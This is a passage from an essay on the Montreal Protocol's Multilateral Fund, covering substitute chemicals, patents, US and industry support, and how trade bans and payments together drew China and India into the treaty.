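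Even at the highest forecast price, the substitute chemical would have added little to the cost of a refrigerator. If the cooling circuit holds 150 grams, paying $12 a kilogram instead of $1.50 adds $1.58. The larger expense was redesigning the compressor and re-equipping the factory, which is what the Fund mostly paid for.

Fire protection had the poorest choice of substitutes. HFC-227ea, the closest match for halon 1301, was more toxic and at least 40 per cent less efficient. In India, ordinary dry powder could replace about 60 per cent of the halon 1211 used in portable extinguishers.

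Much of the change required no new chemical. Seidel and colleagues estimate that recycling, leak prevention and entirely different processes have replaced up to 85 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

### How a substitute makes a promise payable

Donors cannot tell how much they owe in incremental costs until they know what the recipient has to buy. When a refrigerator maker chooses HFC-134a, engineers can list the compressors, filling machines and leak detectors it needs. Suppliers can quote for them, and the Fund Secretariat can compare the total with earlier conversions. By the late 1990s the Executive Committee had approved 251 conversions to HFC-134a and 16 to hydrocarbon refrigerants. Once the conversion is finished, an inspector can check that the new line works and that the owner has scrapped the old one.

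Without a known substitute, donors would have had to pay for research. Nobody could have predicted how long it would take or whether it would work, and an auditor would have struggled to tell an honest failure from wasted money.

A standard price also let donors limit what they paid. A supplier quoted one large Indian firm $1 million for the technology to make fire-extinguishing powder. The Fund's rules would have covered only about $450,000, and the firm decided the project was not viable. In other cases, firms and consumers made up the difference. The UN climate panel's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* points out that the Fund's cost per kilogram leaves out what firms and consumers spent.

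### Whether regulation or technology came first

Some scholars think substitutes made it possible for governments to agree on a treaty. If American firms had replacements ready, a ban on CFCs would cost them little and might bring them customers. DeSombre argues that this gets the order wrong. Her account of DuPont's decision to stop its research and then resume it in 1986 relies on *Ozone Diplomacy*, a history by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick.

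Industry statements support DeSombre. In 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American producers and users, concluded that fully satisfactory alternatives "will not become available in the foreseeable future". She finds that companies really had stopped work on alternatives and were not hiding it, although the industry opposed regulation and had good reason to sound pessimistic. The 1988 panel also named the absence of global controls on CFCs as the most significant barrier to selling alternatives.

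No refrigerator maker would choose a gas at several times the price of CFCs while its competitors could go on using them. Once governments had set limits, a chemical company could invest in a plant knowing that customers would have to buy something other than CFCs. The United States then taxed the old chemicals, at $1.37 a pound for CFC-11 in 1990 and $5.35 in 1995. The 1995 rate was almost $12 a kilogram, more than twice the world price of the substitute HFC-134a at the time.

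However, according to Seidel and colleagues, companies had developed and patented processes for making HFCs after scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974. Hydrocarbon propellants and HCFC-22, a refrigerant, were already on sale in 1987. DuPont and ICI also beat the panel's shortest forecast by three years, which suggests that they had already done some of the work. Most industrialised countries finished their phase-outs ahead of schedule, which could mean that the treaty demanded little of them. DeSombre cites a 1993 study by the policy scholar Edward Parson for this possibility.

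DeSombre has the better case on timing. Chemists knew of the substitute molecules in the 1970s, but companies built no factories to make them until they expected limits. Older alternatives could achieve part of the 50% cut that governments agreed to in 1987, and the first HFC-134a plants opened the same year governments agreed to a full phase-out. The 1987 limits probably brought the substitutes forward, and the substitutes then probably made the full phase-out easier to accept.

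The Fund benefited because companies in donor countries had to switch years before those in Article 5 countries, and so paid for the testing and the early mistakes. When the first limits on CFCs took effect for Article 5 countries in 1999, companies there could buy products that had been on the market for most of a decade. But donors had promised the money in 1990, before they knew how cheap the substitutes would become.

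### Patents and licence fees

A refrigerator maker could buy HFC-134a from any supplier. CFC producers faced a harder problem because they wanted to make the new gas themselves. China, India and South Korea all had CFC producers, most of them locally owned. Zhao and Ortolano report that China's chemical ministry had worried from the start that foreign suppliers would take over the market. The amended treaty directs parties to transfer the best available substitutes and technology to Article 5 countries on fair and favourable terms.

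One Indian producer asked a multinational for the technology to make HFC-134a and received a quote of $25 million. The multinational also offered a joint venture in which it would hold the majority, or a licence that restricted exports. Indian producers calculated that the technology was worth at most $8 million while HFC-134a sold for $4.50 a kilogram, and no more than $2 million once the price fell to $3. They had bought their CFC technology for $1.5 million as recently as the late 1980s.

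The Fund's pricing method could not settle this disagreement. Many firms sell compressors, so competing bids show what one should cost, but only a few companies could sell the process for HFC-134a, and each sale would have created a competitor for the seller.

Accounts differ on whether the Fund would have paid for a licence. Seidel and colleagues note that its list of eligible costs includes patents, designs and royalties. *The gas game*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, claims that the Fund refused to cover them and that developing countries turned to HCFCs as a result. Jha and Hoffmann's study of India suggests why practice differed from the list. The Executive Committee decided to deal first with closing CFC plants and put off its rules on building plants for substitutes. Donors were willing to support home-grown technology only if the country gave up any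 later claim for imported technology, and India found this too strict.

Producers found other ways to get the technology. China spent $17 million of its $150 million grant for closing CFC plants on an HFC-134a factory in Xi'an, which used the Chinese company's own patents and could make 5,000 tonnes a year. That was less than the Indian firm was quoted for the technology alone, although the Chinese company may have added its own money. Two Indian producers commissioned a national laboratory to develop a process in 1993–94, and one Indian company eventually produced HFC-134a. South Korea also gave high priority to developing its own technology, partly because its businesses suspected foreign technology would be outdated or overpriced. By 2015 Article 5 countries were making about half of the world's HFC-134a.

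CEEW, a research institute in Delhi, concludes from this history that patents have not been an obstacle, since many expire during the extra years that the treaty gives developing countries. That understates the problem for HFC-134a. A study for the World Bank found that, even where the basic process was free to use, companies held patents lasting beyond 2010 on catalysts and other improvements.

The newest refrigerants, called HFOs, may be harder to obtain. They warm the climate far less than HFCs, but companies have patented their use in particular equipment as well as the processes for making them. A rival can look for another way to make a chemical, but that does not help if another company has patented its use in air conditioners. The Centre for Science and Environment, a campaign group in Delhi, argues that the Fund has no experience with patents on use.

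The case of HFC-227ea partly supports the worry about patents. Chinese and Russian researchers developed their own process for making the gas, but industry sources expected an American company's patent to stop them selling it. Seidel and Ye (2015), in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund*, are less worried about patents in general, but recommend that the Fund's budgets keep allowing for licence fees. In July 2026 India raised the issue again, this time over propellants for inhalers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

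### Replacing the replacements

The treaty later controlled several of the substitutes that the Fund had paid for. Foam factories that had switched to HCFC-141b had to switch again, and the Kigali Amendment added controls on HFC-134a, which some refrigerator factories had chosen. In 2000 the Committee tried to avoid paying twice in India. Its agreement to end India's CFC production ruled out later funding for closing plants that switched to HCFCs, even if the treaty changed.

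In 2007 the parties brought forward the HCFC deadlines and told the Committee to revise its rules on second conversions. By 2015 the Committee had still not agreed on rules for HCFC producers, although it had approved $385 million over 17 years to end HCFC production in China. That sum was more than twice what it had paid to end China's CFC production.

The Fund probably encouraged some of these choices because it relied on comparing similar projects, which favours technology that other factories have already installed. Hydrocarbon refrigerants were available in the 1990s and would not have needed replacing, but they are flammable, and Indian manufacturers found that the Fund financed HFC-134a more readily.

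Waiting for a better chemical would also have done harm, because factories would have kept using CFCs in the meantime. HFC-134a does not deplete ozone and has about an eighth of the warming effect of CFC-12, so the first conversion was worthwhile even though the Fund later had to pay for a second.

### Uses where substitutes came slowly

Aircraft still rely on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. Industrialised countries stopped producing it in 1994, so airlines depend on recycled gas. TEAP's fire specialists told delegates in July 2026 that the supply would run out around 2035, give or take four years. Aircraft designs now in production will need it for at least another fifty years.

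The European Union and the United States have approved a substitute called 2-BTP, which could replace halon in some of these uses. But governments may restrict it under wider rules on PFAS, a large group of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, so the aviation industry will not commit to it without confidence that it will remain viable for 12 to 25 years. The prospect of regulation started the search for substitutes in 1986, whereas uncertainty about PFAS rules is now delaying the use of one in aircraft.

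Methyl bromide is hard to replace because it kills a wide range of pests, while each alternative works only against some of them or on some crops. Farmers therefore need local trials before they can rely on an alternative. The lack of such trials helps explain why China took so long to ratify the methyl bromide controls.

Countries have since phased out 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide. The treaty still exempts the fumigation of traded goods, and the amount of the gas in the atmosphere has stopped falling. TEAP's specialists say that effective and safer alternatives exist for these uses too. New Zealand and China have cut their consumption sharply over the past decade, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs. The treaty does not require countries to end these uses, so the Fund has no cost of compliance to cover.

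### Comparing the sectors

Within each country, the industries with cheap substitutes switched first. In India these were aerosols and foam, while refrigeration lagged. In Thailand, imports of solvents for cleaning electronics fell by almost 95 per cent after 1993, while CFC use in other industries kept rising. Thai refrigeration companies waited, hoping conversion would become cheaper, and CFC imports began to fall only in 1996, after the government banned CFCs in new household refrigerators and car air conditioners.

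South Korea's aerosol and electronics industries switched quickly without grants, largely because substitutes were inexpensive. The country used too much of the controlled chemicals per person to qualify as an Article 5 country when it joined the Protocol in 1992. When it did qualify, in 1994, it accepted a recommendation not to rely on the Fund.

Other differences between industries could explain part of this pattern. Thailand exported 80 to 90 per cent of the products it made with solvents, mostly to rich countries whose customers cared about the environment, and foreign companies owned many of the factories. Government limits also mattered. *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol*, an OECD paper on six Asian economies, found that those with quotas had been highly effective in cutting CFC use.

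The Fund's grants probably made the most difference where a substitute was known but expensive, as in refrigeration. Offers of money achieved little for years where nobody trusted the substitute, as with methyl bromide in China. The Fund also paid firms to switch to cheap substitutes, which they had reason to do anyway. In India, flexible foam received more of the Fund's support than any other industry, although the alternative cost less than CFCs.

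This comparison between industries is better evidence about recipients than about donors. Donors paid into a single fund for all industries, so it cannot show whether they would have paid less if the substitutes had been worse. Available technology may not be enough to make donors pay, since South Korea and Japan knew how to build the reactors they promised North Korea and still did not finish them. Affordable substitutes gave the Fund's donors something definite to buy, but someone still had to persuade legislatures to pay for it.

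## United States government and industry support

The US Congress mattered more to the Fund than any other legislature because the United States was to pay the largest share. The US government and chemical industry both supported the treaty, but they backed limits on CFCs earlier and more firmly than they backed grants to other countries.

### How the producers changed sides

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans. Manufacturers feared further rules, and in 1980 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, started the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist them, according to *Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy* on SourceWatch, a website critical of corporate lobbying. DuPont had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner (2005), *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It later paused this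 research because, according to SourceWatch, it no longer expected regulation once Ronald Reagan took office.

DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986, when it said it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions. A cap on growth would have let companies go on selling as much as before, but Falkner credits DuPont's offer with ending the industry's united opposition. The Alliance had argued that the science was too uncertain to justify any action, but it too called for international rules while governments were negotiating the treaty. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the talks ended.

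DeSombre argues that American companies expected stricter domestic limits on CFCs with or without a treaty, and preferred rules that would also bind their foreign competitors. If the limits had applied only in the United States, an American refrigerator maker would have paid more for its coolant while its rivals in Europe and Japan kept using cheap CFCs.

White House officials took the possibility of domestic limits seriously. *Stratospheric Ozone Status* (Bledsoe, 1987), a summary of the options sent to a colleague in May 1987, included domestic controls, either instead of an international agreement or alongside one. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2024), a Washington research group, show that State Department officials expected the courts to force the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut CFC use at home if the talks failed.

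Companies also stood to profit from selling replacements, and DuPont had more money and research experience than most of its competitors. Some observers suspected that it supported a treaty to create that market. The suspicion is reasonable, because DuPont revived its research in the same year it changed its position. But it had no replacement for refrigerators ready to sell, and it increased its spending after governments signed the treaty, to more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. The prospect of sales probably explains DuPont's support for stronger limits after 1987 better than it explains the 1986 announcement.

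DuPont went much further in 1988. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The company had promised in 1975 to do so if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. The order of events suggests that the new findings prompted the decision. Thirteen producers from several countries also pooled their toxicity tests of possible replacements.

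The companies were less willing to limit HCFCs and HFCs, the chemicals they planned to sell next. The Alliance, whose members included producers of both, warned governments against setting hasty deadlines for them.

### The American cost-benefit case

Reagan's cabinet was divided too. In early 1987 the State Department and the EPA wanted the treaty to cut CFC use by 20 per cent and then by another 30 per cent. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with support from the commerce and agriculture departments and the White House budget office. They questioned the science and objected to the second cut. State Department and EPA officials replied that a 20 per cent treaty could be worse than none, because governments would think they had done enough.

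The president's Council of Economic Advisers was at first sceptical of regulation. In May 1987 Thomas Moore, a member of the council, sent Bledsoe an analysis of the proposed limits. He estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20 per cent would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. He thought the further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worth its cost. Moore left out non-fatal skin cancers, cataracts and any benefit other than to health. The National Security Archive first published his memorandum in 2024.

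Estimates like these depend on how fast CFC use would have grown without a treaty, and on how much weight to give deaths that are decades away. But even if the freeze and first cut had cost ten times as much as Moore assumed, the benefits would still have been about ten times the costs. His case for the second cut, which the cabinet was arguing about, was more tentative. He expected the freeze and first cut to account for about 93 per cent of the lives the treaty would save.

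Reagan met his advisers on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The Archive still finds his change of mind something of a mystery, but thinks the economists' analysis must have played a major role. Benedick, the American negotiator, credited the secretary of state, George Shultz. The opponents were also politically weak that month because Congress was holding daily hearings on the Iran-Contra scandal. The Senate then approved the treaty unanimously (Benedick 2005).

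Moore was comparing limits on CFC use, not grants to other countries. The next administration had to decide whether to pay for those.

### The 1990 refusal and reversal

By the spring of 1990 European governments had proposed a fund of about $100 million to help developing countries give up CFCs. George H. W. Bush's administration had repeatedly endorsed the idea of such help. But on 9 May, at talks in Geneva, American officials announced that they would oppose the fund.

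The White House said it was more sensible to use the World Bank's existing money. A World Bank spokesman replied that the bank did not have enough, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990). Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, and his budget director, Richard Darman, had shaped the policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990). The Christian Science Monitor opinion article *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking* accused them of overriding the specialists at the EPA and the State Department, and put the likely cost to the United States at $25 million to $75 million over three years.

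DeSombre attributes the refusal to fear of precedent. If the United States agreed to new money for ozone, developing countries could ask for the same on climate change, where the bill would be much larger. The sum for ozone was so small that it is unlikely to have been the main objection.

Senators Claiborne Pell and Joseph Lieberman attacked the decision, and Senator Al Gore called it "pigheaded and obstinate", according to Time. Within two weeks, senators had introduced a bill to provide American support for the fund, as the Roanoke Times' *Ozone Threat* (1990) reported. Allied governments lobbied Bush, and British prime minister Margaret Thatcher urged him to change course. In June Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, warned that American opposition could unravel the treaty.

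The critics' best evidence concerned China and India, which had warned in 1989 that they would not sign unless developed countries paid much of their costs. DeSombre cites a forecast by the campaign group Friends of the Earth that China and India alone would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. American officials accepted the point. One told the Associated Press that refusing to help would alienate heavy producers such as China and India and keep them from signing the amended treaty (Roanoke Times, 16 June 1990).

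On 15 June, five days before the London conference opened, the White House reversed its position. Sununu (1990), in *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu on the Establishment of an International Fund*, proposed a new fund under the World Bank's control. He set three conditions for such aid: adequate scientific evidence of the cause of the problem, strong evidence that the planned steps would solve it, and a "reasonable and predictable" cost. He also insisted that the fund set no precedent. An administration source said the United States would pay $25 million of an expected $100 million.

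By the time delegates met in London, the estimated need had risen to $240 million for the first three years. A quarter of that would be $60 million, still within the range in the Christian Science Monitor's article. China presented its own cost estimate of about $40 million, which closely matched Tolba's, so donors could see that China, at least, was not making an open-ended demand.

The American condition that the fund set no precedent did not hold. DeSombre notes that every major global environmental agreement since then has included aid for developing countries' incremental costs.

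The United States soon became one of the Fund's defenders and, according to the White House (1992), made the first contribution. France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had by then fallen behind on their payments for 1991 and 1992, and they pressed for the Global Environment Facility to absorb the Fund. According to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*, William Reilly, the head of the EPA, publicly criticised governments that would not reaffirm their commitment. Thatcher had urged Bush to pay two years earlier, but she had left office by the time Britain was in arrears.

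### How far industry backed the Fund

The Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times named allied governments, senators and Tolba among those who pressed for the reversal in 1990, but not DuPont or the Alliance. Chemical manufacturers attended the London conference, so they may have lobbied in private. But two years after DuPont had promised to give up CFCs, the White House refused to provide the money, so industry support for limits was not enough to secure it.

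Companies had a reason to want the Fund because, as DeSombre notes, much of its money buys equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in donor countries. In 2002 the Alliance, by then renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, urged the George W. Bush administration to keep supporting the treaty. Its counsel, Kevin Fay, called compliance by all countries and the phase-out in developing countries the most important remaining step, ACHR News (2002) reported. Fay was endorsing the phase-out that the grants paid for, which is weaker evidence of industry support for the Fund than a campaign for the grants themselves would be.

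A company's gain from the Fund is also less certain than its gain from limits on the old chemicals, which oblige its customers to stop buying them. A grant lets a factory buy new equipment, but the supplier may be Japanese or Italian, and China used some of its grant to build an HFC-134a plant that could compete with American producers.

Fay supported the funding more directly in 2025, when it was at risk. *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025) quotes him as saying that the United States should keep supporting the international process, partly because this promotes American technology and jobs abroad. But the article's clearest defence of the Fund came from Josh Klein, a former Democratic aide on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who called it critical to creating markets for American products in developing countries.

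### Support for HFC limits, 2017–2022

Since 2017 the main industry groups have supported limits on HFCs under both Republican and Democratic presidents. In Donald Trump's first year in office, his administration announced its support for the Kigali Amendment, with industry's backing, at a meeting of the treaty's parties. The parties also agreed a $540 million budget for the Fund at that meeting, according to NRDC's *Montreal Protocol Birthday Talks End on Upbeat Note*.

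Domestic rules again helped to unite the companies. In 2017 a federal court blocked the EPA's attempt to regulate HFCs, and 13 states passed their own laws over the next three years. Rabe (2026) argues in *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* that these laws gave Congress a reason to act, because national companies would otherwise have faced different requirements in different states. In 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires a phase-down of HFCs, and Trump signed it. The act also barred states from adding certain rules for five years.

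The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 with the votes of more than 20 Republicans. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had campaigned for the 2020 law and for ratification. It argued that American companies were already changing their products and that ratification would open foreign markets to them.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the second Trump administration asked Congress to cancel $437 million that it had already appropriated for international organisations and programmes, including all the money for the Montreal Protocol. Congress agreed in July as part of a package that cancelled about $9 billion of spending. The same month, House Republicans published a bill for fiscal 2026 (beginning October 2025) that provided nothing for the account that includes the Protocol (Davidson, 2025, *House bill for State Department funding guts climate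 programs*).

That bill did not become law in its original form. Congress first passed a temporary measure that kept spending at 2025 levels until the end of January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Negotiators from both parties and both houses then agreed on a full-year bill, which Trump signed on 3 February (Giamo and Harrington, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2026 Foreign Affairs Appropriations, Explained*).

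The final act probably gave the Fund no new American money for fiscal 2026, but the evidence is thin. Rabe, writing in April 2026, says that Congress "has halted" American contributions to the Fund, but he gives no figure and may mean the cancellation of July 2025. Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*, which is earlier and less specific, reported that both houses had agreed to fund UN programmes that the White House wanted to eliminate, but did not say whether the Fund was one of them.

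U.S. funding for fiscal 2027 was also unsettled. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8595* (2026), the main foreign affairs spending bill for that year, was introduced on 30 April 2026 and had not passed the House by May. American delegates continued to negotiate the Fund's next budget in July, but Congress would have to appropriate the U.S. share of whatever the parties agreed.

Schonhardt reports that the United States has provided roughly a quarter of the Fund's money since 1991. That share of all pledges to the end of 2025 would be about $1.3 billion. The United States owed about $116 million for 2024–2026, or 22 per cent of new contributions. If it missed two annual payments, the Fund would lose about $77 million, nearly 15 per cent of the new contributions due from all donors over the three years.

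### Industry support as a guarantee of payment

The table compares industry's position with the government's treatment of limits and of money. The last entry is uncertain for the reasons above.

| Period | Main industry groups | Limits on chemicals | Money for the Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1990 | Supported limits | White House backed a full CFC phase-out | Refused |
| June 1990 | Supported limits | White House backed a full CFC phase-out | Accepted |
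| 2017–2022 | Supported HFC limits | AIM Act passed, Kigali Amendment ratified | New budgets agreed |
| 2025–2026 | Supported HFC limits | AIM Act still in force | 2025 money cancelled, probably none for 2026 |

Industry's position was much the same in every row, so something else must explain why the government's willingness to pay changed. In 1990 the cause was pressure from allies and senators and the risk of losing China and India. In 2025 the president wanted to cut foreign aid in general, and his party controlled both houses of Congress.

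Industry has done better at protecting the limits, although the AIM Act has been under pressure too. Rabe expected the EPA to issue rules in 2026 that would delay parts of it, possibly by up to a decade. Some companies have challenged technical provisions in court, including the tracking codes meant to deter smuggling. But by April 2026, nobody in Congress had formally tried to repeal the act, and Trump had not begun to withdraw the United States from the Kigali Amendment.

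Congressional procedure helps explain the difference. The AIM Act stays in force unless Congress repeals it, so its supporters need only enough votes to block a repeal. Contributions to the Fund need a new majority every year, and Congress can cancel money it has already approved. Companies also have more to lose if the United States leaves the treaty than if it stops contributing to the Fund. Leaving could shut them out of foreign markets under the treaty's trade rules, while ending the contributions would barely affect any one company's sales.

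Industry support probably made payment easier in ordinary years, because members of Congress could vote for the ozone money without defying a lobby opposed to it. GAO reported in 2002 that the United States had come much closer to meeting its pledge to the Fund than its pledge under the climate convention, which many American companies opposed.

In 2025, senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, from the package that cancelled the Protocol's money. Congress could therefore spare programmes that enough members were determined to save, but it did not spare the Fund, even though the Chamber of Commerce and the Alliance supported the treaty.

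## What donors got in return: participation, trade controls and compliance

When Congress cancelled the Fund's money in 2025, American companies and consumers lost almost nothing immediately. Refusing to pay looked more dangerous in 1990, because China and India were still outside the treaty and could have built enough CFC plants to offset much of the donors' own cuts. Perhaps donors paid because they needed such countries to join. If so, we would expect donors to have been most willing to pay while a recipient could still hurt them by staying out.

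### What China and India could withhold

Both countries opposed the 1987 treaty outright. Tieszen cites a former official in India's environment ministry who thought it grossly unfair to make poor countries pay for problems that others had created.

Their bargaining power came more from the CFCs they might use later than from those they already used. Both had their own CFC plants and rising demand for refrigerators. By 1997 China accounted for 30 per cent of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals and 34 per cent of production, according to Zhao and Ortolano. Its share had grown partly because industrialised countries were giving the chemicals up, but its own demand was growing too. China had joined the treaty in 1991, so it faced a freeze in 1999 and an end date for CFCs in 2010, neither of which would have applied to it as a non-party.

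Early estimates of the aid needed were $1.4 billion for China and $1.964 billion for India, together 14 times the $240 million donors offered for the first three years. The two governments probably accepted the smaller sum because the treaty also promised to meet their agreed costs in later years. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, still faced criticism at home for not getting more.

Donors gained a lot because a tonne of CFCs released in China harms Americans about as much as a tonne released in Texas. In 1987 a White House economist estimated that the treaty's first limits would prevent almost a million American deaths. If growing CFC use in China and India would have cancelled even a tenth of that benefit, then the American share of the Fund's first budget, about $60 million, was a small price to prevent it.

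### The ban on trade with non-parties

The treaty also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that did not. Article 4 barred parties from importing the original CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in 1990, and from exporting them to non-parties starting in 1993. It extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined could keep trading if the parties agreed that it was meeting the limits.

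Negotiators had also planned to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. The parties dropped the idea after experts advised that it was impracticable.

In 1991 China imported 40 per cent of the CFCs it used, so the export ban threatened its factories' supplies as well as its refrigerator sales. By 1997 imports had fallen to 5 per cent of its consumption, and a ban would have hurt mainly its exports of finished goods. India had planned to expand its CFC production, but its potential market shrank as more countries joined. It signed in 1992 because of the lost trade and the promise of payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

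Few companies made the chemicals, which probably made enforcement easier. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of 15 manufacturers in the early years.

A threat to cut off trade works only if others believe it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that this threat was credible because governments feared "leakage", meaning that factories using CFCs would move to countries without limits. A government that had just closed its own CFC plants would gain by carrying out the threat, because doing so would keep out cheap CFC goods from elsewhere.

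The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a weaker penalty. Its parties could stop an offender from trading emission permits. But banning a large seller would have raised the price for every country that needed to buy permits, so those countries would have been reluctant to punish it.

### Why the treaty needed both

In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009), Barrett argues that the Fund left developing countries no worse off for joining because it paid their incremental costs, while the trade ban left them worse off if they stayed out.

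A trade ban without payment would have made poor countries pay for a problem they had not caused. Barrett thinks such penalties lack legitimacy and may provoke a trade war. But if donors offer only payment, a large country can keep refusing in the hope of a better offer.

The early history is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The 1987 treaty contained the trade bans but no fund, and China and India stayed out. However, when the parties agreed to create the Fund in June 1990, only the ban on importing the chemicals was in force, so nobody knows whether the two countries would have stayed out once the export and product bans took effect. South Korea, a heavy exporter, joined in 1992 without qualifying for the Fund's money. For a country like that, access to foreign markets may have been enough reason to join.

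Trade bans and grants together were sometimes not enough to persuade a country to accept controls. In 1997 the parties agreed to ban trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted the controls on it. Six years later, China still had not accepted them, despite the ban and the grants on offer.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how payment and penalty interact. Suppose the donors act as one group and the recipients as another. The donors have already given up CFCs. The recipients will use 80,000 tonnes a year if they stay outside the treaty and none if they join.

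Each thousand tonnes does $2 million of harm to donors and $0.5 million to recipients. If the recipients join, donors avoid $160 million of harm a year and recipients avoid $40 million, but switching to other chemicals costs the recipients $60 million a year.

Without payment or a trade ban, the recipients would stay out, because they would spend $60 million to gain $40 million. Any payment above $20 million would make joining worthwhile, and donors would gain from paying anything up to $160 million.

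Now suppose a trade ban costs the recipients $15 million a year if they stay out of the treaty. The ban costs donors $4 million in lost exports, but it also cuts CFC use outside the treaty by 10,000 tonnes, which is worth $20 million to donors. Donors therefore gain $16 million by imposing the ban, so the recipients have reason to believe the threat. The table compares each outcome with the recipients staying out and trading freely.

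| Outcome | Recipients ($ million a year) | Donors ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out, free trade | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out, trade ban | –15 | +16 |
| Join, no payment | –20 | +160 |
| Join, payment of $10 million | –10 | +150 |
| Join, full incremental cost of $60 million | +40 | +100 |

The ban alone fails, because the recipients would rather lose $15 million than $20 million. But it cuts the payment they need from $20 million to $5 million. If the ban cost them $25 million, they would join without payment.

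Under the treaty, donors pay the full incremental cost, which is much more than this minimum. They could have offered less, but they would have had to guess the least each country would accept, and recipients would have had reason to overstate it. Paying the full cost is also easier to defend as fair. In the example, donors still prefer paying it to relying on the ban if each thousand tonnes does them more than $0.8 million of harm a year.

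### What one donor loses by not paying

The example treats donors as a single group, but each government decides for itself whether to pay. Suppose one donor owes 22 per cent of the $60 million, or $13.2 million, and suffers 30 per cent of the harm to donors. If it defaults and the recipients cut 22 per cent less, 17,600 tonnes stay in use. That does $35.2 million of harm to donors, of which the defaulter bears about $10.6 million, less than the $13.2 million it saved. Donors as a group are still worse off.

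Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding Global Public Goods*, model a recipient that demands money from donors, who can pay jointly or separately. They find that donors rely on joint funding when, among other things, their preferences are relatively similar. The ozone donors fit this condition fairly well, since they had all accepted the same limits.

Article 5 makes defaulting worse for the donor. Under it, developing countries' capacity to comply depends on the promised money and technology, so a shortfall weakens the limits as well as the projects. Suppose the default in the example gave some recipients a lawful reason to stop cutting, and those recipients accounted for half of the CFC use. Then 40,000 tonnes would stay in use, and the defaulter would bear $24 million of harm, nearly twice what it had saved.

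The parties decide what to do in each case, so the clause deters donors only if they expect a large country to use it and the other parties to accept that country's argument.

Donors that stopped paying would also not have seen the damage for years. Developing countries did not have to freeze their CFC use until 1999, so a donor that stopped in 1993 might have seen no country break a limit for six years, and the harm to the ozone layer would have come later still. Refusing to pay in 1990 would have led to losses much sooner, because China and India could have declined to join.

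This fits the suspicion that some donors made less effort to pay once developing countries had ratified. According to Zhao and Ortolano, Chinese officials wanted to finish well before the treaty's deadlines partly because they feared that donors would lose interest and stop paying.

In 2000, DeSombre worried that large developing countries would take the money and then refuse to finish the phase-out. She saw this danger as a direct result of how the treaty had enticed them to join. They did phase out CFCs, so her fear proved mistaken for the chemicals she was writing about.

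Recipients regained some leverage whenever the parties added chemicals to the treaty, because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. By the end of October 2025, 169 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Most developing countries that have ratified do not have to cut HFCs until 2029, so donors that underpay now will again wait several years to see the result.

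The treaty also does not punish a defaulting donor automatically. The trade ban applies to countries outside the treaty, and the United States remained a party after Congress cancelled its contribution. Four months later, the other parties elected it to the Executive Committee for another year.

### Nuclear assistance and climate finance

The IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear technology has no comparable link to compliance. A state's promise never to acquire nuclear weapons still binds it if donors stop paying. Yet members paid 95 per cent of the 2024 funding target. Donors will evidently pay a small bill even when they don't fear that recipients would otherwise stop complying.

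The nuclear system has a form of trade penalty. Since 1992 the main suppliers have generally refused to sell nuclear equipment to states other than the recognised nuclear powers unless those states accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. But in 2008 the suppliers exempted India, a large market that had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear ban hurt the suppliers' own exporters, whereas the ozone ban protected the parties' factories from competition.

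Climate donors had less to lose. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits on developing countries' emissions, so those countries had no limits to breach if rich countries failed to pay. Penalties for rich countries were also weak. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess later, plus a 30 per cent penalty, but it could refuse to join the next round unless the other parties gave it an easier target. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above its Kyoto target, and its government gave up trying to meet the target.

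Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target. Many developing countries made part of theirs conditional on receiving money, which resembles the link in Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol. But the Paris Agreement has no trade ban, and nobody can easily tell whether a missed cut resulted from a missing payment. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The agreement imposed no trade penalty for it.

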